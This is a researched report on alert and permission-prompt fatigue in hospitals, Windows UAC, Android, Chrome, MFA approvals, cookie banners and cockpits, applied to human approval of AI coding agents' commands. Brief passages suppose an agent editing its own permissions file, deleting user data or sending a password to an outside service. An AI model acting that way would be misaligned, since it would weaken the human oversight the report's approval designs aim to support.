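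Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, except in one study where they overrode 27% of alerts for serious overdoses. Rates have stayed high since. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

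### When is an override wrong?

Overriding an alert is often correct. The patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years, or the allergy in the record may be out of date. The clinician may also know about the risk and plan to monitor it with blood tests. An override is wrong only if the clinician should have changed the order and didn't, for example because they missed or misunderstood the alert.

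To tell these cases apart, researchers ask pharmacists, physicians or nurses to compare the patient's record and the clinician's stated reason with criteria based on published guidelines. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers within a study usually agreed, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

The table uses figures from Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient care, as reported by Poly and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

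| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and wrong to override the kidney ones. The override rate alone would not have shown this difference. Researchers studying approval prompts could likewise have experts judge whether a sample of approved actions should have been approved.

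Judgments about whether an override was appropriate depend heavily on the criteria and the setting. In another study by Nanji and colleagues, at a teaching hospital, reviewers judged 62% of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, compared with 12% in their other study. Across the whole review, the share of overrides judged appropriate for these alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. High agreement between two reviewers shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently.

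Harm to patients is a more direct measure. In three studies cited by van der Sijs, between 2.3% and 6% of overrides preceded a drug-related injury, but the override did not necessarily cause the injury. In one of the studies, clinicians could have prevented an injury in only 0.8% of overrides, and in another they could have prevented none.

Poly and colleagues list five studies in which inappropriate overrides increased adverse events. In one of the five, according to van der Sijs, none of the injuries was preventable. Inappropriate overrides can clearly harm patients, but these studies don't give a reliable estimate of how often they do.

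### Is the cause workload or repetition?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for high override rates. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitization, which is close to habituation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times. Hospitals might reduce overload by showing fewer useless alerts, and desensitization by replacing old alerts or changing how they look.

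The researchers analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software had shown them 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how often they accepted reminders, but for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. For example, an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder per visit and to about 10% with two. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

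This comparison is between clinicians, so it doesn't show that any individual clinician became less responsive as reminders increased. Those who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients for whom the advice was less suitable.

Clinicians can also have good reason to dismiss repeated alerts. After overriding the first reminder for a patient, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. Many had probably already made a decision and saw no reason to change it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* likewise found that clinicians rarely accepted an alert about a drug the patient had taken before. As with Chrome's certificate warnings, people can look more careless than they are when software doesn't save their earlier decisions.

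Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six new reminders from the month they first appeared. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a decline, and more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. The researchers therefore rejected desensitization as an explanation.

The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because monthly averages would miss a decline within the first few showings, like the one in the experiments on security warnings. The clinicians had also seen thousands of earlier reminders. If habituation carried over to the new ones, clinicians would have paid them little attention from the start, so acceptance could not have fallen much.

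Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial of alerts that asked doctors to refer patients to a research study. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which does fit desensitization.

The timing of alerts may also matter. The reminders in New York generally appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment because they had opened the record for another purpose.

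### What happened when hospitals reduced alarms?

Boston Medical Center made one of the largest reported reductions in alarms by widening the limits on some monitors and reclassifying alarms by urgency. According to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*, alarms on a 24-bed cardiac unit fell from 88,000 a week to 10,000, or from about 520 per bed per day to about 60. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, the weekly total fell from 1 million to 400,000.

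Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that the hospital moved alarms for unusually fast or slow heart rates to the highest level, "crisis", rather than simply turning alarms off. Staff therefore heard far fewer alarms, but the remaining ones required more attention.

Paine and colleagues report that adverse events did not increase, which is a weaker result than an improvement in patients' health. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's director of clinical engineering said that staff also responded to more of the remaining alarms. This is encouraging, but it is an observation by someone involved in the project, and the hospital had no comparison group.

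Elsewhere, such changes have been less successful. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit. The staff switched off several kinds of alarm, delayed oxygen alarms by 10 seconds and provided standard training, but these changes were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

A short delay before an alarm sounds can remove many alarms because patients often recover without help. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms at one newborn intensive care unit stopped before anyone silenced them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that a 10-second delay could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms. Lowering the oxygen limit that triggers the alarm from 90% to 88% could remove up to 30%, and doing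 both could remove up to 55%.

Loosening alarm limits or delaying alarms can mean that staff learn of a real emergency too late. In a randomized trial described by Paine and colleagues, lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of low oxygen. Drew and colleagues found a similar tradeoff for a dangerous fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of 168 accurate alarms for it lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. But all 12 were life-threatening, so the researchers considered a 30-second delay too long and favored 10 seconds.

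Paine and colleagues found only one project that reported better patient outcomes. After a hospital introduced wider alarm limits and alarm delays, staff carried out fewer emergency rescues and moved fewer patients to intensive care. But the hospital had begun monitoring all its high-risk patients at the same time, which could explain the improvement by itself.

### Removing and ranking drug alerts

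Evidence on reducing drug alerts is weaker still. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it turned off irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. This doesn't necessarily mean that the pharmacists paid more attention. They originally accepted seven of every 100 alerts. If the hospital had removed 50 that they always overrode, they would have accepted seven of the remaining 50, an override rate of 86%, without changing their behavior.

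Even so, the pharmacists would have had half as many interruptions. But alerts that are safe to remove can be hard to find. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) analyzed a month of overrides at a Dutch hospital and interviewed 18 physicians and six pharmacists. They concluded that opportunities to safely turn off frequently overridden alerts were limited.

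A less drastic option is to rank alerts by severity and interrupt clinicians only for the most serious. This works only if the ranking is good. In one study that van der Sijs reviewed, clinicians overrode 27% of high-level overdose alerts and 53% of low-level ones. In another, they overrode 89% of high-level drug interaction alerts, slightly more than the 85% for low-level ones. Either the second system ranked its alerts badly or its users had stopped paying attention to the ranking.

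Some researchers now use machine learning to hide alerts that a particular clinician is likely to override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that this approach, like ranking, has proved feasible in single-site studies, but feasibility is a much lower standard than improving patients' health.

A filter trained only on overrides could also make existing mistakes permanent. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and wrong to override the kidney alerts. To train a filter to distinguish the two, developers would need experts' judgments about which overrides were appropriate. The same problem would arise if an agent used a user's past approvals to learn which actions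 to stop asking about.

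## What happened when operating systems and phones asked for permission?

The maker of an operating system can push software developers to write programs that cause fewer interruptions, whereas hospitals can do little about the heartbeats and prescriptions that set off their alerts. Microsoft did this with User Account Control (UAC), which it introduced in Windows Vista in 2007. UAC is a close precedent for agent approvals because Windows halts a program that tries to do something powerful until a person allows or refuses the action.

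### Why Windows began asking

Before Vista, more than 90% of Windows users ran with administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*. These rights let any program change the whole system, so a virus could turn off the firewall. A standard account was safer but inconvenient. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that standard users of Windows XP could not even view the time zone in the clock settings, because Windows treated it like the clock, which affects security.

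Because nearly everyone was an administrator, developers wrote programs that relied on administrator rights, often by accident. A program might save its settings in an area reserved for the system. These programs failed in a standard account, which gave people another reason to stay administrators.

Windows Vista gave each administrator two sets of rights. Programs started with a standard user's rights, and if one needed more, Windows displayed a prompt. If the user agreed, Windows "elevated" the program, or ran it with administrator rights. Installing software, opening the device manager and turning off the firewall all triggered prompts. Administrators only had to click to approve, while standard users had to enter an administrator's password, so a parent could control what a child installed.

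The rest of the screen went dim because Windows had switched to a "secure desktop" that ordinary programs could not draw on. Otherwise, a malicious program could have covered the publisher's name in the prompt with a more trustworthy one.

The dimmed screen therefore guaranteed that the prompt was genuine, but the prompt might not contain enough information for a good decision. If a program had no digital signature, the prompt identified it only by its file name. Malware already on the computer could wait for the user to run an unsigned `Setup.exe` and swap in a malicious file with the same name. The prompt also didn't list the code files that a program would load once it started.

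### What Microsoft measured

Microsoft collected usage data from customers who had agreed to share it. Fathi's *User Account Control* compares Vista's first months with 2008, after the SP1 update. A session lasts from logging on to logging off or 24 hours, whichever is shorter.

| Measure | Early Vista | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
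| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The approval rate did not fall as prompts became rarer. Fathi worried that users were answering out of habit, but the approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether they were. The same is true of Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a Windows Vista prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new designs that highlighted verified publishers and showed where a file came from, 83% could explain the prompt.

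Poor wording was therefore probably a large part of the problem. But the new designs were also unfamiliar, and novelty alone can revive attention, so some of the gain might have disappeared as people got used to them. People who can explain a prompt might also still approve a dangerous program.

Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. Some tasks triggered two in a row. For example, running a downloaded program produced a warning from Internet Explorer and then a UAC prompt.

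### Fewer prompts in Windows 7

For Windows 7, Microsoft first reduced the number of tasks that needed administrator rights. Standard users could now refresh the computer's network address, view the firewall settings and install drivers from Windows Update without a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*. Microsoft expected about 29% fewer prompts than in Vista, Computerworld reported in *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

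Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four levels that users could choose from:

- **Always notify:** Windows asks before every system-level change, as in Vista.
- **Notify only when programs make changes:** Windows asks when other software wants to change the system, but not when the user changes Windows settings. This was the default.
- **The same, without the secure desktop:** the prompt appears on the normal screen.
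- **Never notify:** UAC is off.

The default level depended on silent elevation, in which Windows gave many of its own components administrator rights without asking the user. To qualify, a component needed Microsoft's digital signature for Windows code and had to be in a folder that standard users could not change. The command prompt met both conditions, but Microsoft excluded it because developers could have used it to run their own commands with administrator rights.

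To choose the default, Microsoft gave half of a group of test users the new setting and the other half "Always notify". In *Update on UAC*, DeVaan reports that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 4% of sessions with the new setting had more than two prompts, compared with 15% of sessions with "Always notify". The two groups had similar rates of malware infection.

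The infection result is reassuring but weak. DeVaan does not say how many people took part, and Microsoft counted only the infections that its own security software removed. The limit of two prompts measures annoyance, not the point at which people stop noticing dangerous requests. Still, a coding agent that asks for approval of every command could exceed it within minutes.

### Was UAC a security barrier?

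In early 2009, while Windows 7 was still in testing, the independent researchers Rafael Rivera and Long Zheng published a script that could turn UAC off without a prompt, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Plans To Fix UAC Security in Windows 7 RC* (2009). By default, Windows no longer asked before changing its own settings, including the UAC level, so the script only had to send the control panel the keystrokes a user would have typed.

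Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, because an attacker would first have to get the script running on the computer. "UAC is not a security boundary", DeVaan wrote. Microsoft uses "security boundary" to mean a barrier that it intends no one to cross without permission and that it will fix if someone finds a way through. Russinovich had already written in 2007, in a post quoted in Microsoft's *Very informative UAC blog post from Mark Russinovich*, that UAC prompts did not create such a boundary.

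Many commenters on DeVaan's post accepted the new default but wanted one exception. One compared the situation to a visit from a child's friend, who can take a drink from the fridge without asking but should not remove the lock from a bedroom door.

Microsoft relented within days, announcing in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that Windows would block simulated keystrokes to the UAC settings and ask for confirmation before changing the UAC level. It compared this to requiring the old password when someone sets a new one. A request to change the approval rules, such as a coding agent's attempt to edit its own permissions file, deserves separate treatment because it affects every later request.

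A second, harder objection was that malware could insert its code into a trusted Windows program and use silent elevation to gain administrator rights. Russinovich agreed, but replied that malware could also trick people into approving prompts, as in the `Setup.exe` example. Even without administrator rights, it could steal or delete all of a user's files. He concluded that the new default was no more or less secure against malware than "Always notify".

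Users could still refuse to install software they distrusted. But once malware was running, even reading every prompt carefully gave them only limited protection.

### Developers changed their programs

Russinovich describes the main goal of UAC as making it practical to use Windows without administrator rights. That required developers to stop writing programs that needed those rights. According to CRN's *Microsoft Exec*, David Cross, a Microsoft manager who worked on UAC, said at a 2008 conference, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users". Annoyed users were meant to pressure the companies whose software caused the prompts.

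The pressure seems to have worked, as the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell by 78%. Other companies removed many of the most common prompts, so the number of Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes rose from 17 to 29. Some of the overall decline may have happened because people install less software as their computers get older, but Fathi and Russinovich both credit developers with a real change. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft's data showed that 88% of Vista users left UAC on despite the annoyance.

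This goal also explains why Microsoft rejected a popular request to let users list programs that could always run with administrator rights, much like the "don't ask again" option in a coding agent. Russinovich sympathized, but thought developers would have their installers add their programs to the list instead of fixing them. Saved exceptions spare users repeated prompts, but they also remove the incentive to fix whatever causes the prompts.

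UAC therefore did more to change software than to help users make decisions. Prompts can put this kind of pressure on an agent's maker too, if the maker can reduce the number of prompts by giving the agent a restricted area to work in. They are less useful when only the person who sees them can do anything about them.

### Administrator Protection

Microsoft has since reversed part of the Windows 7 compromise. *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) describes a feature that removes silent elevation because malware had exploited it. Users must authorize every administrative action, and Microsoft recommends combining the feature with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft warns that people may see more prompts and advises developers to avoid needing administrator rights.

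The larger change comes after the user agrees. Under UAC, a program with administrator rights shared settings and files with the user's ordinary programs, which gave malware a way to interfere with it. With Administrator Protection, Windows runs the program through a hidden, separate account and removes the administrator rights when the program ends. This separation protects the user even if they do not read the prompt.

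Microsoft disabled Administrator protection after finding a reliability problem during testing. It began a new rollout with *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). The feature is off by default, although in 2025 Microsoft had hoped to turn it on for everyone soon. Microsoft's technical documentation, *Administrator protection*, calls the feature a new security boundary, but the August release notes say it is not formally classified as one.

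A fingerprint shows that an authorized person is present, but not that they have read the request. Unlike retyping a dialog's key text, touching a fingerprint sensor is the same action for every request, so it could become as automatic as clicking "Yes".

The August update also introduced containers that limit the files, network connections and other resources a coding agent can use. Like the separate administrator account, these limits work whether or not anyone reads a prompt.

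### Android: asking when an app needs access

Early versions of Android listed all the permissions an app wanted before the user installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

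Before 2015, Android timed its list of permissions poorly, showing it after people had decided to install the app. They also couldn't refuse one permission and still use the app. In 2015, Android 6 began asking for sensitive permissions individually while the app was running. The reason for a camera request is clear when someone has just tapped a camera button, but the same request from a flashlight app looks suspicious.

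An answer given in one situation may not suit another. Someone who lets a map app use their location while driving may not want it to do so in the background. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 Android users and trained a program to predict their permission decisions from the context. It was right 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as the usual method of asking once and reusing the answer.

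Android 11, released in 2020, lets people grant some permissions only once and withdraws permissions from apps they have not used for several months. A coding agent's permanent saved rules have neither safeguard, so a command that a developer approved for test data may later run on a live database.

### Chrome: quieter requests for notifications

Websites can ask for permission to send notifications that appear even when their pages are closed. In *"Shhh...be quiet!"* (2021), Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues found that these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Users granted only 10% of them on computers and 21% on Android.

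In 2020 Google introduced a less intrusive version of Chrome's notification permission request, which on computers appears as a small icon in the address bar. Chrome uses it when a person is likely to refuse, either because they have repeatedly refused notifications or because other people usually refuse them from that site. In an experiment with more than 40 million users, the quieter design reduced unnecessary responses to prompts by up to 30%, while the rate at which people granted permission fell by less than 5%.

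Chrome's quiet notification requests work because ignoring them is safe. If Chrome wrongly predicts a refusal, the user may miss some notifications but can still click the icon to allow them. An agent, however, could delete the user's data if its approval system wrongly predicts that they would approve an action. An agent could safely use quiet requests for actions that can wait, as long as it does nothing until the user answers.

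### Login approvals: making people enter a number

Many companies protect accounts by sending an approval request to the owner's phone after someone enters the password. An attacker who has stolen a password can keep trying to log in until the owner taps "Approve", a technique known as push bombing or a multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue attack. Uber reported that an attacker broke into its systems this way in 2022, after a contractor who had initially refused the requests accepted one.

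Microsoft estimated in 2022 that about 1% of users accept such a request the first time. If the chance stayed at 1% for each request, a person sent 50 requests would have about a 40% chance of accepting at least one. The real chance per request could rise as the person tires of the interruptions, or fall as they become suspicious.

A person may approve an attacker's request out of habituation, but may also notice every request and approve one just to make them stop. Limiting the number of requests helps in either case, because otherwise the attacker decides how often the phone interrupts its owner.

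Microsoft and other companies responded with number matching, which Microsoft made mandatory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in 2023. The login screen shows a number, and the user must enter it on the phone. Someone who is not logging in cannot see the number, so they cannot approve the request by reflex. An attacker can still call the victim, pretend to be from technical support and tell them the number.

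Number matching works because it connects the request to something the user is doing at that moment. To get the same effect when approving an agent's command, the user would have to enter something that depends on the command, such as the name of the database the agent is about to delete. Copying a number would not be enough, because the number would appear whether the command was safe or dangerous.

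## Why did cookie banners produce clicks rather than choices?

Cookie banners show what can happen when the company asking for permission wants a particular answer. Microsoft had little to gain when a Windows user approved a program, but a website that sells targeted advertising earns more when visitors agree to tracking. European law required these sites to ask, and many designed their banners to steer visitors toward agreeing.

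### Two laws behind one banner

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in, while others let advertising companies recognize the same person on different sites. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, explain how two European laws divide the subject:

- **The ePrivacy Directive** covers storing or reading data on someone's device, even if the data isn't personal. Since an amendment in 2009, a site must first explain its purpose and get consent, unless the cookie is strictly necessary for a service the person requested.
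- **The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)**, in force since May 2018, covers what companies do with personal data afterward. It also sets the standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

The directive therefore determines when a site must ask for consent, and the GDPR determines what counts as consent. Scrolling down the page or leaving a pre-ticked box alone does not count. Regulators also expect refusing to be as easy as accepting, according to *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020).

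A site that uses only necessary cookies needs no banner, but most sites rely on outside services for advertising, visitor statistics or videos, and these usually store their own cookies. A consent request must name the companies and purposes involved, so agreeing on one site doesn't cover the next. Browsers could once send a "Do Not Track" signal on the user's behalf, but sites were free to ignore it. Each site therefore asks separately. In figures cited by Utz and colleagues, the share of 6,579 popular European sites with a banner rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% after the GDPR took effect.

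### Dialogs that resemble license agreements

People had years of practice at dismissing consent requests before most of these banners appeared. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed less often when the request was polite or the buttons presented the decision as voluntary. They agreed more often the more the dialog resembled a software license agreement. More than half answered in under eight seconds, too little time to read the whole notice, according to a passage quoted in Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?*

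The researchers concluded that license agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs blindly. A license agreement normally blocks the software until the user agrees, so people learn that only one answer works. Habituation to routine notifications carried over to security warnings in a similar way. However, the researchers did not measure how many license agreements participants had seen. People also learn that they can refuse when the wording presents a decision as voluntary, so some of those who refused may have been reading carefully.

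### Position and pre-ticked boxes

Utz and colleagues tested cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. In the first of three experiments, they showed 14,135 visitors the same banner in different positions on the screen. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar across the top. The researchers think the corner banner got more responses because it covered the text people had come to read.

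The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, varied the options. Highlighting the "Accept" button on a banner with no other choice raised acceptance among phone users from 39.2% to 50.8%. Pre-ticking the boxes for different kinds of cookie had a much larger effect. The table covers only people who accepted or refused everything. It compares the shopping site with about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other sites.

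| Boxes at the start | Accepted everything: shopping site | Accepted everything: Cookiebot |
|---|---|---|
| All unticked | 0.16% | 5.59% |
| All ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |

Most visitors to the shopping site never answered the banner, so pre-ticking did not persuade more than 80% of all visitors to accept tracking. When the boxes were pre-ticked, about 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were unticked.

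Most people who answered apparently left the boxes as they were and pressed "Submit". The site recorded this as consent if the boxes started ticked and as refusal if they started empty, so either record is weak evidence of what the person wanted.

### Removing the refuse button

Nouwens and colleagues examined how often real banners used such designs. In September 2019 they collected five companies' banners from 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and checked them against three legal conditions. Consent had to require a clear action, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could start ticked.

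Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button for refusing everything, 56.2% pre-ticked optional boxes, and 32.5% treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent. Probably even fewer fully complied with the law, because the researchers did not check other requirements, such as adequate explanations. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a separate inspection of 300 news sites that found manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, on 297 of them.

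The researchers then tested how some common designs affected acceptance. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on every fourth new page during their normal browsing. Each person responded to eight designs, four times each. Removing the "Reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the page (95% confidence interval 15 to 29) and by 23 points for banners that did not. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points.

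People could still refuse on a later page, but 93% of their interactions never went past the first one. This is surprising because in the Chrome experiments, a second click stopped almost nobody from continuing past a certificate warning. Perhaps people will click twice when they are determined to reach a website, but not when they have only a mild preference for privacy. Utz and colleagues found that some people do care enough to keep clicking. When every box was pre-ticked, people refused nearly as often as they did with a simple "Decline" button, although refusing took five or six more clicks.

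The participants were mostly young, educated and recruited through a computer science mailing list, so 22 points is a rough estimate of the effect on the public. But a larger experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) supports the general finding. It also randomized cookie banners, and putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people toward whatever was easier to reach. Even without manipulation, people accepted all cookies more than half the time.

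### Three reasons for the reflexive click

"Consent fatigue" usually means that people answer privacy requests less carefully because they have seen so many. In the exit survey by Nouwens and colleagues, 25 of the 40 participants said their answers did not fully match their preferences, and some blamed the number of pop-ups. Of 61 people in the German survey who had clicked the banner, 44 said it annoyed them and 13 said they clicked out of habit.

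These reports come from people who chose to answer a survey. None of the experiments measured how a person's answers changed as they saw more banners, though repetition very likely matters, given how quickly attention to other repeated dialogs falls.

The evidence for **manipulative design** is much stronger. Utz and colleagues assigned visitors to different banners regardless of how many they had seen before, so differences in past exposure cannot explain the effect of pre-ticked boxes. Sites also have an incentive to choose designs that increase consent, because they profit from it while visitors bear any loss of privacy.

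People rarely see the consequences of their answer to a cookie banner, so it is hard for them to learn which answer is better. The page usually looks the same after either click, and any harm from tracking may come much later and from a company they have never heard of. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. When sites also described these companies, the text averaged nearly 8,000 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

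People also misunderstood what refusing would do. When Utz and colleagues asked, 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the site, and another 17 thought parts of it would stop working. Twelve expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. They were sometimes right. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 sites, 12.3% of which sent a consent signal before the visitor had made any choice.

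### Which causes could an agent's maker create?

The maker of an AI agent could create all three. Repetition is the easiest, because it follows directly from asking about every command.

Agent vendors have less reason to manipulate users than advertising sites do. A vendor gains when an agent finishes its work without interruption, but loses customers if the agent deletes their data. Even so, a vendor could favor approval through small design choices, such as highlighting "Yes", making the Enter key select it or hiding "No" in a menu. The Claude Code prompt described earlier lets a user save a "Yes" as a rule but not a "No". That may be a reasonable convenience, since people probably approve the same test command more often than they refuse it, but it makes future approvals easier without doing the same for refusals. A vendor's incentives would be most like an advertising site's if it asked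 for something it wanted for itself, such as permission to train models on a customer's code.

A developer will probably notice a missing folder but may never notice that an agent sent a password to an outside service. A prompt that shows only a long command can hide such a consequence as effectively as a list of 315 advertising companies. The agent's maker can often make consequences clearer, for example by showing which files a command will delete before it runs.

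### The attempt to reduce banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One of its stated aims was to limit consent fatigue, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The proposal would have moved the rules on cookie consent into the GDPR and made two main changes to how sites ask:

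- **Lasting refusals:** visitors could refuse with one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months.
- **Browser signals:** people could set their preferences in the browser, and websites would have to obey them.

National governments have accepted only part of this. In June 2026, their representatives in the Council of the EU dropped the browser signal but kept the one-click refusal and six-month wait in the draft, PPC Land reported. On October 21 they agreed on a negotiating position that deletes both of the Commission's new articles on cookies. The position instead lists six purposes that need no consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page they appear on, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). After a refusal, a site would have to wait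 four months before asking again.

None of this is law. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations with the Council can begin, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says this will probably happen in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

The browser signal would reduce repeated requests far more than the waiting period would. Suppose a person regularly visits 50 sites that request consent to track them, and always refuses. If every site asks again as soon as it is allowed to, a six-month wait permits 100 requests a year and a four-month wait permits 150. Neither wait prevents new sites from asking a first time. With a binding signal, the person could refuse once for all sites, and no site could use its banner design to change the answer.

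Privacy groups disagree about how to achieve this. Nineteen organizations campaigning to "kill the cookie banner" asked EU lawmakers in September to adopt the Commission's plan, which they consider the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that they want the signal to be binding for each company and purpose. That would let people give more detailed answers than a single yes or no. EDRi (2026), a European digital rights network, also supports more lasting refusals, but it wants the rules to stay in the ePrivacy framework and argues that any changes need a separate proposal and a full impact assessment.

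Another part of the package would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which matters for cookies because the GDPR does not protect data outside that definition. The EU's data protection regulators objected to the change, and the Council rejected it.

Many publishers depend on targeted advertising, so they have a financial reason to resist making refusal easy and lasting. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the loss of the browser signal to intensive lobbying and identifies Germany and Google among the signal's opponents. An adviser to the European Publishers Council told The Capitol Forum that she did not expect the Commission's plan to affect banners, because it kept the article that first required cookie consent (*EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*).

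## How do cockpits and control rooms decide which alerts a person sees?

Engineers decide which conditions deserve a cockpit alert, how urgent each one is and when the system should hold the alert back. They make these decisions long before any flight, because the manufacturer must show a safety authority that pilots will notice and understand the alerts before it can sell the aircraft. Refineries and power plants use similar methods, which spread after accidents where operators faced more alarms than they could read.

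### Three levels of urgency

In aviation, "alert" is the general term and "warning" means only the most urgent kind. The American certification rule, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, sorts alerts into three categories by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. The table combines the rule with the advice on sounds in the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide for manufacturers.

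| Category | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Color | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | One tone for all warnings, or a special tone or voice |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | A different tone |
| Advisory | Without urgency | Perhaps later | Any except red or green | Usually none |

For example, an engine fire is a warning, while the loss of one of several hydraulic systems is typically a caution. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. The guide recommends a spoken command, such as "Pull up", for the few dangers that leave pilots no time to read a message, such as rising ground ahead.

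The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. The FAA's concern, which is close to habituation, is that pilots who saw these colors all the time could become desensitized to them. For similar reasons, the guide recommends fewer than 10 distinct tones in a cockpit.

Like hospital researchers, the FAA distinguishes false alerts, which come from a fault in the alerting system, from nuisance alerts, which a working system gives when they aren't needed. Manufacturers must minimize the effects of both.

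Pilots can press a button to stop the sound or flashing light of most alerts, but the next fault will set it off again. If the alerting system itself breaks and keeps distracting them, they need a way to turn off the sound or light altogether. The rule requires designers to place that control where nobody can operate it by accident or by "habitual reflexive action", and to show clearly that the alert is off.

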